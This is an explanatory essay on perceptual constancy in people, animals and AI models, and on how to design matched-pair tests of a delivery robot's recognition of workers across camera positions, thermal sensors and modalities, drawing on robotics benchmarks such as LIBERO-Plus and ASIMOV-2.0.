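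Millard, Sperandio and Chouinard (2025), in *The size-distance scaling of real objects and afterimages*, asked 20 people to judge the size of rings on a screen between about 2 and 6 metres away. On average, their judgements deviated from perfect scaling by 17 per cent with both eyes, 21 per cent with one eye and 40 per cent in darkness. The same people also judged afterimages, the shapes that linger after someone stares at a bright figure. An afterimage stays the same size on the retina wherever the person looks, and it carries no distance information. With both eyes and some light in the room, people scaled afterimages as accurately as real rings. In darkness, the deviation for afterimages reached 82 per cent.

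Size constancy was better for real rings in the dark than for discs in the tunnel, probably because the participants who saw the rings used both eyes at short range. *Development of size constancy in children* reports that the turning and focusing of the eyes are reliable distance cues up to about 2 metres, that the difference between the two eyes' images works best up to several metres, and that cues available to one eye, such as perspective, work at all distances. A system can therefore show good size constancy in a small test room but lose much of it across an outdoor yard.

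On level ground, the robot's software could calculate the distance D to a worker as h / tan φ, where h is the camera's height and φ is the angle of the worker's feet below the horizon. People also use this angle to judge distance, and they misjudge it when prisms alter the angle. Suppose the company moves the camera from a 3 m mast to the bumper, 0.5 m above the ground, and nobody updates h. For a worker 10 m away, tan φ is now 0.05, so the software computes 3/0.05, or 60 m. The robot may recognise the worker and still not brake, because it places the worker six times too far away.

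### Colour

Lighting makes a surface's colour ambiguous, much as distance makes an object's size ambiguous. In any band of wavelengths, the light that reaches the eye from a matt surface is the product of the illumination and the surface's reflectance, the fraction of light it reflects. A single measurement of that light isn't enough to work out both. For example, a white wall in dim light and a grey wall in bright light may send the same light to the eye.

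Edwin Land showed that people see something close to a surface's reflectance, the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength, even when the lighting changes. He lit a display of coloured patches with red, green and blue lights and measured the light coming from a white patch. He then changed the lights until a green patch sent the eye the same intensities as the white patch had. Viewers still saw the patch as green, so they must have been using information from the rest of the display.

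Part of the explanation is that cells in the retina adapt to the prevailing light, while cells in the visual cortex compare neighbouring areas. A simple algorithm from the same line of research applies the rule from Balthazar's example, that the brightest region is white, to red, green and blue separately. It divides each pixel's red, green and blue values by the highest value of that colour in the image. Suppose a green carton reflects 0.2 of the red light, 0.6 of the green and 0.2 of the blue. At sunset, when the light is 1.0 red, 0.5 green and 0.3 blue, the camera receives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.06 from the carton. If a white wall is in view, the highest values are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, and the division recovers the carton's true reflectance. But if the brightest thing in view is a yellow van that reflects 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the highest values are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.09. The division gives about 0.22,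 0.67 and 0.67, which makes the green carton look turquoise.

People also misjudge an object's colour when a scene has few clues about its lighting. In 2015 a photograph of a dress became famous because some people saw the dress as blue and black and others saw it as white and gold. Those who thought the dress was in bluish shadow tended to see white and gold.

Experimenters usually measure colour constancy by asking an observer to adjust a patch under one light until it matches a surface under another. The constancy index is 1 − b/a, where a is the distance, in a colour space, between the match that perfect constancy would produce and a match of the raw light, and b is the distance between the observer's match and the perfect one. An observer who misses by 3 units when a is 10 scores 0.7. Published values run from below 0.3 to above 0.8, partly because experimenters give different instructions.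 Arend and Reeves, in *Simultaneous Color Constancy* (1986), found much higher constancy when they asked observers to make two patches look cut from the same paper than when they asked for the same hue and saturation. A vision-language model's colour constancy may likewise seem different depending on whether a tester asks what colour a carton is or whether two pictures show the same carton.

Thermal cameras have their own ambiguity because each reading combines the heat a surface emits with the heat it reflects. Polished steel emits little heat and reflects a lot, so after the camera swap, the robot might mistake a worker's reflection in a steel door for a second person.

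### Viewpoint

Turning an object hides some of its surfaces and reveals others, so the visual system can't correct for the change with a single extra number such as distance. In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman proposed the theory of recognition-by-components, in which people recognise an object by dividing it into simple volumes called geons, such as bricks, cylinders and cones, and encoding how they are joined. They identify geons by properties that look the same from most angles, such as whether an edge is straight or curved. People would therefore be able to distinguish a mug, which has a handle on its side, from a bucket, which has one on top, at almost any angle. View-based theories hold instead that people store particular views of an object and recognise a new view by its similarity to the stored ones.

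If recognition depends on structure, a new view that shows the same parts should be as easy to recognise as an old one. Biederman and Gerhardstein reported this result in 1993, both for familiar objects that people named after a brief flash and for unfamiliar objects built from distinctive geons. In 1992, Bülthoff and Edelman had found that new views were harder to recognise when the objects were computer-generated shapes resembling bent wire or lumpy amoebas. Observers learned each object from two viewpoints 75 degrees apart. They then did best on views between those two, worse on views further round the same circle, and worst on views from a perpendicular direction. This pattern suggests that they interpolated between stored views rather than using a full three-dimensional model.

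Each team had chosen objects that favoured its own theory. Tarr and colleagues partly settled the dispute in 1998 by testing single geons, which should be the easiest case for the structural account, and found that rotation still impaired recognition. Distinctive parts seem to reduce the dependence on familiar views without removing it. A standing worker's head, trunk and limbs show from most directions, but a worker curled up on the ground shows few distinct parts. A detector therefore needs training on similar views to recognise the curled-up worker, and the robot's training pictures contained none.

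People also need more time to recognise objects from unusual views. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) discusses earlier research which found that recognition time rises linearly with an object's angle from upright. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people recognised 98.9 per cent of objects in unusual poses when viewing time was unlimited, 88.4 per cent when it was 150 milliseconds and 69.8 per cent when it was 40 milliseconds. They still recognised 90.2 per cent of upright objects at 40 milliseconds. The brain evidently does further work on an unusual pose after the first 40 milliseconds.

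A feed-forward network, in which the signal passes through each layer once, spends the same time on every image. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* suggests that people's advantage comes from recurrent processing, in which later stages feed back into earlier ones. It also suggests that extra training pictures are probably not an easy fix, because this would require pictures of a very large number of objects in odd poses.

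### From touch to sight

In 1688 William Molyneux wrote to the philosopher John Locke to ask whether a person born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognise them by sight alone if they became able to see.

Richard Held and colleagues tested five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth except for some sensitivity to light. Surgeons had removed cataracts from four of them and given the fifth a new cornea. Patients felt or saw a large, simple shape from a children's set, then had to pick it out from a pair; there were 20 pairs in all. Within two days of surgery, they averaged 98 per cent correct when they used touch both times and 92 per cent when they used sight both times. When they felt the shape first and then had to find it by sight, they averaged 58 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The team later retested three patients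 with new shapes, one of them after only five days. Without any training in between, the three now recognised by sight about 80 per cent of the shapes they had touched, according to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*.

*Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* describes a dispute over what the patients' initial failure shows. The philosopher John Schwenkler objects that the patients could have matched shapes by sight from low-level features, such as the number of lines, without seeing them as solid shapes. If so, they could not yet see solid shapes to connect with the ones they touched, and the experiment provides little evidence about the connection itself.

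Chicks avoid this difficulty because they hatch with working vision. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) hatched chicks in complete darkness and kept them there for at least 24 hours with either smooth cubes or cubes studded with metal bolts. The first time each chick saw light, it was shown both kinds of cube behind a mesh. Of 103 chicks, 72 approached a cube. Those that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61 per cent of their choosing time near the smooth one, compared with 45 per cent for those that had lived with bumpy cubes.

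The difference between the groups is statistically reliable but modest, since the chicks raised with bumpy cubes divided their time almost evenly. It shows that some transfer from touch to sight does not require experience of the two together, although telling smooth from bumpy is easier than telling a cube from a sphere. Human newborns may have a similar ability, which years without sight may have weakened in Held's patients.

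Bumblebees can recognise shapes across sight and touch. In *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses* (2020), Solvi and colleagues trained bees to find sugar at cubes but not spheres, or the reverse. Some bees learned in the light, behind a barrier that kept them from touching the objects, and others learned by touch in the dark. Both groups could then tell the shapes apart with the other sense. In *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns*, bees that had learned how a scent was arranged on an artificial flower then preferred the same arrangement as a visible pattern. But Versace and colleagues point out that the bees in the shape experiment were adults that had already used sight and touch together, so they could have learned the link between the two earlier in life.

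Held's patients scored near-perfectly within each sense but could barely link the two. A robot could have the same gap even if its camera detector and text understanding each passed their own tests. Only a test that presents a person in one modality and requires the robot to recognise them in the other would reveal it.

### Neurons that respond to a picture and a name

Human adults connect pictures with words as well as with touch. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga and colleagues, 2005) describes recordings from eight patients whose doctors had placed electrodes in their brains to find the source of their epilepsy. Of the 993 units recorded, each a single neuron or a small cluster, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to varied pictures of the same person or thing. One unit fired at photographs of the actress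 Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman, and her written name. In 2009 the group reported neurons that also responded to a person's spoken name. Some did so for people the patient had first met a day or two earlier.

Such neurons, often called concept cells, resemble the signal an engineer would want for "person", but they are less specific than the best-known examples suggest. A neuron that fired at pictures of Jennifer Aniston also fired at pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Ison and colleagues (2015) showed 14 patients composite pictures of a person at a landmark. After a few viewings, some neurons that had responded only to the person began to respond to the landmark by itself.

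A unit that responds to both the picture and the word may still respond to things that merely appear with people, like the orange vests on the robot's site. Experimenters can show a patient only a limited set of pictures, so they can't say what else would activate a given cell. The same limit applies to anyone who labels a network unit from a few examples.

### Adapting to a changed sensor

A wedge prism in front of the eyes shifts the whole scene to one side. With a 10-degree shift, a target 2 m away appears about 35 cm from its true position. People who throw at it miss, correct themselves over tens of throws, and then miss on the other side when they take the prisms off. This after-effect shows that they have recalibrated and aren't just deliberately aiming to one side. However, Martin and colleagues found in *Throwing while looking through prisms* (1996) that adaptation of an overhand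 throw often failed to carry over to an underhand throw with the same arm.

In 1958, long before the Molyneux experiment, Held and Alan Hein reported that people adapted to a prism if they watched their arm through it while moving the arm themselves, but not if an apparatus moved it. In 1963 they published an experiment with ten pairs of kittens raised mostly in the dark. For some hours each day, one kitten of each pair walked round a carousel and pulled the other along in a gondola, so that both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to put out a paw to meet an approaching surface, but the passengers did not. Later experiments produced some prism adaptation without voluntary movement when people had other evidence that their arm was not where it appeared to be. Self-movement may therefore matter mainly because it reveals errors.

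Sensory substitution sends the information through a different sense. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues, in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969), connected a television camera to 400 vibrating points in the back of a dentist's chair. With training, blind people learned to recognise objects such as a telephone. They came to perceive the objects as being in front of them if they controlled the camera themselves. Otherwise they felt only patterns on their skin. Bach-y-Rita later reported that trained users kept their skill when the vibrating points moved from the back to the abdomen, or when the camera moved from the hand to the head. Their skill didn't depend on particular patches of skin, and the delivery robot needs the same kind of stability.

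A misaligned camera has the same effect as a prism, and the robot can correct for it in the same way, by driving towards a marker at a known position and measuring the error. Learning what a person looks like in thermal images this way would be unsafe, because the robot could hit someone. It has to get that feedback from recordings in which the workers' positions are known.

### People and image models compared

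Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, compared neural networks with more than 300 people. Each trial showed one object from two viewpoints, along with a different object, and the task was to pick the different one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, people averaged 78.9. VGGT, a network trained on sets of photographs of the same scene to predict depth and the position of each camera, scored 83.0, which was not significantly different from the human average. DINOv2, a network trained on single images, scored 28.5.

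VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so DINOv2's features must contain much of the information the task needs. VGGT adds the ability to relate one view to another. The comparison somewhat favours VGGT, because the team scored it by its confidence that two images matched and scored DINOv2 by the raw similarity of its features. The result is still good evidence that trained networks can reach human-level viewpoint constancy.

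The vision-language models that many agents use have done much worse when they must relate views. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapted a spatial memory test that clinicians use to detect early Alzheimer's disease. The observer studies a computer-generated landscape with four peaks, then picks it out from four candidates shown in different lighting and usually from a different viewpoint.

| Observer | Same viewpoint | Camera moved 45 degrees or more |
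|---|---|---|
| One human | 100% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 39% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (instruct version) | 90% | 19% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

One person's results show that the task is possible, but are a poor guide to how well people do in general. In 10 of 14 errors, the person chose the landscape whose layout was closest to the right one, while the models' wrong choices showed no such preference. Gemini's score on moved views rose from 39 to 85 per cent, and GPT's from 31 to 55, when Frey replaced the wrong candidates with ones whose layouts differed by about 31 m instead of 7 m. Both models therefore seem to represent the layout, but too coarsely for the harder version. An error of several metres is too large for a robot that has to remember which side of a container a worker is on.

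Larger models don't always do better. Between the Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, accuracy from the same viewpoint rose from 30 to 75 per cent, but accuracy after a camera move fell from 29 to 20. By contrast, in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 models of the GPT-4o generation and found that a tenfold increase in parameters went with about 12 more percentage points of overall accuracy. The models averaged 72 per cent on questions about shape constancy, 59 on colour and 58 on size.

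The most likely explanation for the conflict is that most of their questions used photographs, many of familiar objects, so knowing how such things usually look could help, whereas Frey's landscapes were new to everyone. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning* (2026) supports this explanation, since the models it tested for rotational invariance did well on real-world photographs and worst on symbolic sketches. In the yard, a worker in ordinary clothes is a familiar object, but the arrangement of people and cartons on a given night is unfamiliar.

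A robot with several cameras must also work out when two images show the same person. Suppose one camera shows workers A and B and another shows B and C. There are three workers, but adding the counts gives four and taking the larger count gives two. *OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve vision-language models on similar problems, using objects in pairs of photographs. When both photographs showed the same objects, so that the larger count was correct, the models scored between 45.5 and 81.5 per cent. When each photograph showed something missing from the other, they scored between 4.5 and 50 per cent.

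In another task, the researchers added an object to one of two views of a scene, and the models had to say whether both views could show the same unchanged scene. The views contradicted each other only if the added object's location was visible in both. All twelve models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and two answered "yes" every time. An agent with this weakness could miss a contradiction between its cameras, which might be the only sign that one of them has failed.

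### What carries over to a robot

An engineer can start by asking which second measurement each goal concept depends on. If the robot's old camera came with a depth sensor and the thermal camera doesn't, the robot loses its source of distance measurements, and the engineer has to supply another or limit what the robot may do. Testing only the person detector would miss this, because the detector might still find everyone but put them at the wrong distance.

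The chicks show that transfer between inputs is sometimes built in, but an engineer can't tell in advance whether a given network has it. It is safer to assume that the robot must learn it, and then to test whether it has. Held's patients improved within days through ordinary use of both senses. The robot could likewise carry both cameras at first, with only the old one controlling braking, so that the company can compare their outputs before relying on the new one.

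Human constancy is partial even in good conditions, so the robot also needs a margin for error. If its distance estimates can be 20 per cent too long, a worker it places at 10 m may be only 8.3 m away, so it should brake for the shorter distance. The margin should grow when cues disappear, as they did in Holway and Boring's tunnel.

The biological evidence is a weaker guide to how a trained network will behave. People keep recalibrating throughout their lives, while many deployed networks have fixed parameters. Human vision also developed in a world of sunlight and solid ground, so its success there is little evidence of how a network trained on colour photographs will handle thermal images. People and networks can also get similar scores by different methods. VGGT needed more layers to solve the problems that took people longer, but Bonnen and colleagues caution that this may only mean the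 same problems are hard for both. Unlike VGGT, people move their eyes to collect evidence. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* found pictures that every network got wrong and most people got right even at 40 milliseconds, and others where the reverse was true. A tester who picks only views that look difficult to people will therefore miss some of the views on which the robot fails.

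## Testing recognition across viewpoints, sensors and modalities

A recognition test checks the stability condition on a sample of states. The company can run one before it relies on the thermal camera, but it has to design the test so that it can trace a wrong answer to a cause.

### Choosing the shifts

A tester starts by listing the shifts the robot will encounter and how large they will be. For the delivery robot, these include the lower camera position, the thermal sensor, the dispatcher's messages, rain on the lens, and cartons that occasionally knock the camera a few degrees out of line.

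Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, turned a list of this kind into a test for vision-language-action models. They started from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. They varied seven factors: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and the noise in the image. To change the viewpoint, they moved the camera back to as much as twice its original distance, moved it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. A claim that a model is "robust to camera changes" means little without such figures, because a model may tolerate a two-degree turn and fail after a large move.

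The tester should also keep some shifts out of the training data. The software that produces test scenes can also produce training scenes, and a model trained on those has already seen the kinds of shift in the test. *Leap-VLA* (2026) makes this distinction by comparing the scores of its November 2026 robot model with those of other models that had not trained on LIBERO-Plus data.

### Making matched pairs

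Each test item should be a matched pair of inputs showing the same people and objects in the same positions. This is easy in a simulator, which can freeze a scene, render it from two cameras and read C(s) from its own records. Fei and colleagues automated the process and produced 10,030 test tasks.

However, simulated objects may not look like the things they stand for. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) introduces w²VLA, a robot model that uses a separate vision model to find the object named in a command. The vision model worked well on real tabletops, even cluttered ones. In the simulated benchmark LIBERO, where the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box, the part of the image that it matched most strongly to the object's name was never on the target in 3,775 steps. Tsagkas and colleagues blame the simulator's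 small, plain objects. A tester with only the simulated result might have rejected a vision model that works on real tabletops.

With real sensors, the usual method is to mount both cameras on the robot and trigger them together. If the cameras are 20 cm apart, their viewing angles on a person 2 m away differ by almost 6 degrees, so the paired images differ in viewpoint as well as sensor. Hwang and colleagues avoided this in *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection* (2015) with a beam splitter, which sends the same view to a colour camera and a thermal one. They drove the equipment around by day and night and collected about 95,000 image pairs.

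A cheaper method uses a generative model to convert old colour pictures into thermal ones. But a colour picture doesn't show whether a pipe is hot, so the converted picture may show the pipe at the wrong temperature. Converted pictures can test whether the robot copes with the general look of thermal images, but not whether it can tell workers from hot pipes.

The tester must also choose between frozen scenes and live runs. In a frozen scene, the robot answers a question about a fixed input, so the pair stays matched. In a live run, the robot acts on what it sees, so two runs that start in the same situation soon diverge if it turns left with one camera and right with the other. Frozen scenes are better for testing recognition, while live runs reveal errors that build up as the robot moves. Old recordings are convenient for frozen tests but contain only the situations that someone filmed.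 If nobody in them is lying down, the company has to stage new scenes.

With paired scenes, the tester should also count the workers whom the robot finds with only one of the cameras. Suppose the robot sees 200 scenes that each contain a worker, and finds the worker in 180 of them with each camera. Both rates are 90 per cent, but the robot may have found 15 workers only in colour and another 15 only in thermal. Switching from colour to thermal would then put 15 people at new risk, which the two averages would not reveal. The tester should look at those 15 scenes individually, since they may share a feature such as insulated clothing.

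*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) counts paired outcomes in this way to compare robot models on 1,506 shared tasks from LIBERO-Plus. For one pair of models, 31 of the tasks with camera changes succeeded only with the new model and 28 only with the older one. The net difference is 3 tasks, but the outcomes differed on 59. Each model tried each task only once, so some of the 59 may be due to chance. A tester can estimate how many by running the same model twice on the same input.

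### Changing one factor, then several

If the company tests the new camera only on the bumper at night in the rain, it won't know which change caused a failure. It should therefore change one factor at a time. But the robot will face several changes at once, and their combined effect may be worse than the separate results suggest.

Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with only the first or only the second change, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If each change removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present, then

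s₁₁ = s₁₀ × s₀₁ / s₀₀

Fei and colleagues found that the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1 per cent of the time with no change, 59.7 per cent with camera changes and 76.7 per cent with image noise. If the two changes act independently, the success rate with both should be about 47 per cent (0.597 × 0.767 / 0.971).

Fei and colleagues test for independence with a quantity they call the compositionality gap, the covariance of the two changes among successful runs. With S as the sum of the four success rates, their definition simplifies to

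Δ = (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁) / S²

The gap is negative exactly when s₁₁ falls below the independent prediction. In tests of OpenVLA-OFT using six kinds of change, with 2,000 trials for each single change and each pair of changes, the gaps were consistently negative. Multiplying the single-factor results would therefore have overestimated how well this model copes with two changes at once.

If each of seven factors can be changed or unchanged, there are 21 pairs of factors and 128 combinations in all. Including several sizes of change for each factor would give far more. Testing every combination is rarely practical. A reasonable compromise is to test each factor alone, then every pair, and then the larger combinations the robot will encounter at work. A winter night shift, for instance, combines darkness, the thermal image, the low viewpoint and heavy clothing. The rarer the failure the company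 needs to rule out, the more scenes it needs to test for each combination.

### Checking that people can still judge

When the robot fails on a shifted input, the input may lack the information the robot needs. A quick check is to show the same input to people. If they can find the worker in the thermal image, the information is there and the robot has failed to use it.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind test of whether models recognise physical danger. They used five human raters per item. For the videos, they required at least 60 per cent agreement. They also asked raters for the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury, and kept only videos where the standard deviation of the answers was below one second. For the still images, they required at least 80 per cent agreement that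 the image contained an object the robot should not handle.

Such filters make a wrong answer easier to interpret, but they also remove the cases that people find hard, which the robot will still meet at work. The tester should move these cases to a separate list and check whether the robot slows down or asks for help. When raters reject one half of a matched pair, the tester should also remove the other half from the main test so that the two sets still show the same situations.

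Human raters can misjudge what an input contains. Five raters may all mistake a reflection in a steel door for a worker, so a staged scene with known positions is a better source of C(s). People may also miss a faint temperature difference that software can measure. The tester should let raters adjust a thermal image's contrast and see the frames before and after it before deciding that the image lacks the information.

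### What the tests found in robot arms

Fei and colleagues tested ten models, several of which had nearly perfect scores on the original LIBERO tasks. Changing the camera or the arm's starting position lowered scores the most. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the model versions they tested, followed by two from Tsagkas and colleagues, who took the π0.5 figures from another paper.

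| Model | No change | Camera | Lighting | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 25.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 51.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 76.7 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 72.0 | 96.1 | 86.7 |
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 9.8 | 87.0 | 88.1 |

Comparing the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT suggests that a camera on the robot's wrist helps greatly, but the test moved only the outside camera, so the version with a wrist camera kept one familiar view. When Fei and colleagues also replaced the outside camera's picture with a black frame, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of tasks. With both pictures black, success fell to almost zero. The wrist camera therefore works as a backup, and its benefit isn't evidence that the models recognise objects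 from new viewpoints. A delivery robot could gain in the same way by keeping its old camera alongside the new one, as long as a single accident can't disable both.

Rewording the instruction hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT, because the model had learned what to do from the look of the scene. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, the model did about as well as before on one set of tasks, although it did much worse on tasks with many steps. When they changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, because the model tended to go on doing the original task.

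A test of stability therefore needs some changes that should alter the answer. A robot that brakes at the same spot in both the colour and the thermal run might just have learned to brake there, so the tester should also run the scene without the worker, and with the worker somewhere else. Several of Fei and colleagues' models failed a test like this. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table had little effect on their performance, but moving the target object reduced it greatly, which suggests that they had partly memorised the object's position.

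Newer models do better overall but still handle some changes much worse than others. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent success across all the changes in LIBERO-Plus for its model, slightly above π0.5, but only 60.9 per cent under camera changes, 14.9 points behind the best competitor. Leap-VLA has almost the opposite profile, with 77.2 per cent under camera changes and 53.5 per cent under lighting changes. A company choosing a model for a moved camera should therefore compare camera scores, since Leap-VLA's overall score of 69.2 per cent is well below ΔWAM's.

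*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests changes to the physical set-up, including camera position and table height. Moving the camera at one of its more severe settings cut one model's success rate on a set of long tasks from 96.6 to 8.6 per cent, but another's only from 95.0 to 70.4. Sensitivity to camera position therefore varies between models, and training can reduce it considerably. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), for example, training on matched views raised success under camera changes from 16.8 to 87.2 per cent.

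### Finding which link failed

All these scores measure task completion, and a robot can fail a task at any point between sensing and acting. When the camera moved, w²VLA's success rate fell from 88.6 to 9.8 per cent, even though it still had the right location for each object in the image. Tsagkas and colleagues had taken these locations directly from the simulator because w²VLA's vision model could not find LIBERO's plain objects.

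After the camera moved, the failure came in turning the target's location into an arm movement, so better recognition would not have helped. During training, w²VLA had learned which arm movement goes with each position in the image, but what it learned worked only from the original camera position. Once the camera moved, the same position in the image corresponded to a different place on the table, and a correct location sent the arm the wrong way. Image noise doesn't change where things appear, which explains why the model kept 88.1 per cent in that test. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest using depth and camera calibration to convert the location into three-dimensional coordinates.

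Their set-up also shows a general way to find faults. The tester replaces one link's output with the correct value and runs the task again. If the robot now succeeds, that link was at fault. If it still fails, a link later in the chain is at fault, though the replaced link may be faulty too.

Another method is to score each stage of a task separately. In tests on a real arm, Tsagkas and colleagues gave one point for going to the correct object, one for the correct kind of movement and one for completing the task. They had trained π0.5 and another model, OTTER, to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back 5 cm. When they asked for the banana to be rotated, both models usually went to the banana and moved it back. Across four such scenarios, the average score fell from 95.8 to 38.2 per cent for π0.5 and from 93.8 to 30.6 per cent for OTTER. Both models still chose the right object, which a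 single success rate would not have shown.

Even separate scores need checking against what the robot did. When Tsagkas and colleagues added three to five other objects to the table, w²VLA's score for interacting with the right object fell from 100 to 66.7 per cent. w²VLA still selected the right object, but in the failed runs it made errors such as closing its gripper in mid-air.

For the delivery robot, the tester should record the probability that a person is present, the estimated distance, the planned route and the brake command for each matched pair. If the probability is lower with the thermal camera, the problem is in recognition. If the probability stays high but the distance jumps from 10 m to 60 m, the software is probably still using the old camera height. If both are right and the robot drives on, the fault is in its goals or its controls.

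Task success is also a poor measure of safety. A robot that can't detect workers may complete every delivery because nobody was on its route, while one that stops for every shadow fails its deliveries without injuring anyone. The test has to include scenes where the robot would hit a worker if it kept driving, using a dummy in place of the worker and heating the dummy if the camera is thermal.

### Recognising danger in text and video

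The robot-arm tests concern tins and bowls. ASIMOV-2.0 is closer to the goal concept of injury and uses text, images and video. Jindal and colleagues based the text and video parts on reports from American hospital emergency departments. A language model turned the reports into short scenarios, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. A video generator made clips of 5 to 10 seconds in which a safe situation becomes unsafe.

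In the text part, models choose the most likely type of injury from four options, judge its severity, and predict the effect of a proposed action. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the best models of September 2025, averaged 92.3 per cent accuracy on the type of injury. On video, accuracy was 40 points lower for GPT-5, 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1, and down by less for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

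In the image part, the model receives a rule about the robot's body, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kg, and has to point to the objects it may handle. Models broke the rule in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. These figures can't be compared directly with the text scores because the tasks are different.

The large drops on video may not be due to modality alone, because Jindal and colleagues do not report the text and video items as matched pairs. There are 319 text scenarios and 287 videos, and the researchers filtered each set separately. Only 6 of the text scenarios involve no injury, compared with 193 of the videos, which include harmless scenes that look dangerous.

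A difference in the mix of dangerous and harmless scenes can produce a drop by itself. If a model judged 95 per cent of dangerous scenes and 60 per cent of harmless ones correctly in both text and video, and every item counted towards its score, it would score (313 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.60) / 319, or 94 per cent, on the text set and (94 × 0.95 + 193 × 0.60) / 287, or 71 per cent, on the video set. The 23-point gap would come entirely from the mix. These rates are invented, and the benchmark may score harmless scenes differently, but the example shows why the drops of 27 and 40 points don't measure how much video lowers a model's score.

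The video results are still evidence of a weakness in GPT-5 and Claude. Gemini's smaller drop on the same clips shows that the clips contained much of what a model needed, so the other two failed to use available information. The results don't show how much better GPT-5 and Claude would have done if someone had described the same clips to them in words.

A tester could ask people to write down what happens in each clip, give the model the clip and the description separately, and compare its answers item by item. A description such as "a child has a pill in his mouth" already identifies the pill, which may be the hardest part of understanding the clip. The tester could therefore also use a vaguer description, such as "a child puts a small white object in his mouth", which leaves the model to work out the danger. If the model fails on the clip but succeeds with the vaguer description, it probably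 missed the object. If it succeeds only when the description names the pill, it may have seen the object without recognising what it was. The same comparison works for moral dilemmas presented in text and images, although those test the model's priorities rather than its recognition.

Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, report that Google DeepMind's later models improve on Gemini 3.0 Flash in recognising injury risks, by 6 per cent in text and 10 per cent in video. Video gained more, so the gap between the two has probably narrowed, but these gains don't show how large a gap remains. Graesser and Xu also warn that their single-camera and multi-camera scores for judging success are not comparable, because the two tests contain different examples. The same caution applies to comparing ASIMOV-2.0's text and video scores.

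In July 2026 Google DeepMind released the Gemini Robotics 2 family of models. One of them, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans a robot's tasks and hands the movements to other models. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. It also did better than version 1.6 and other leading models on Human Proximity, a benchmark that tests whether a model detects people close to the robot. The delivery robot needs nearly the same kind of recognition, and a company could repeat the test with matched pairs from its own two cameras.

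The same release added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six responses to a hazard, including asking for clarification, recovering without help and calling a person. Such tests can give credit to a robot that cannot recognise something but responds sensibly, whereas a benchmark that accepts only "danger" or "no danger" treats that robot like one that guesses wrongly.

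Despite their better scores, these models are still not suitable as the only safeguard, for example when a robot drives among workers. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

### Finding people with a different sensor

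The "sensor noise" in LIBERO-Plus consists of blur and similar distortions added to ordinary colour pictures, so a model that handles it may still fail with a new kind of sensor. The thermal-image tests described earlier don't establish whether a model can handle such a change either, because they did not use matched pairs. Hwang and colleagues' paired recordings are better suited to testing this. In their experiments, a detector that received both colour and thermal images missed fewer pedestrians than one that received colour alone. This supports using the two cameras together, but a detector trained on both may still fail when it has to rely on one.

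For the delivery robot, temperature is the first factor to vary. The test should include cold nights and sunlit asphalt, as well as scenes where the background is about as warm as the worker's clothing. The worker's outline may then almost disappear from the thermal image while remaining obvious in the colour image.

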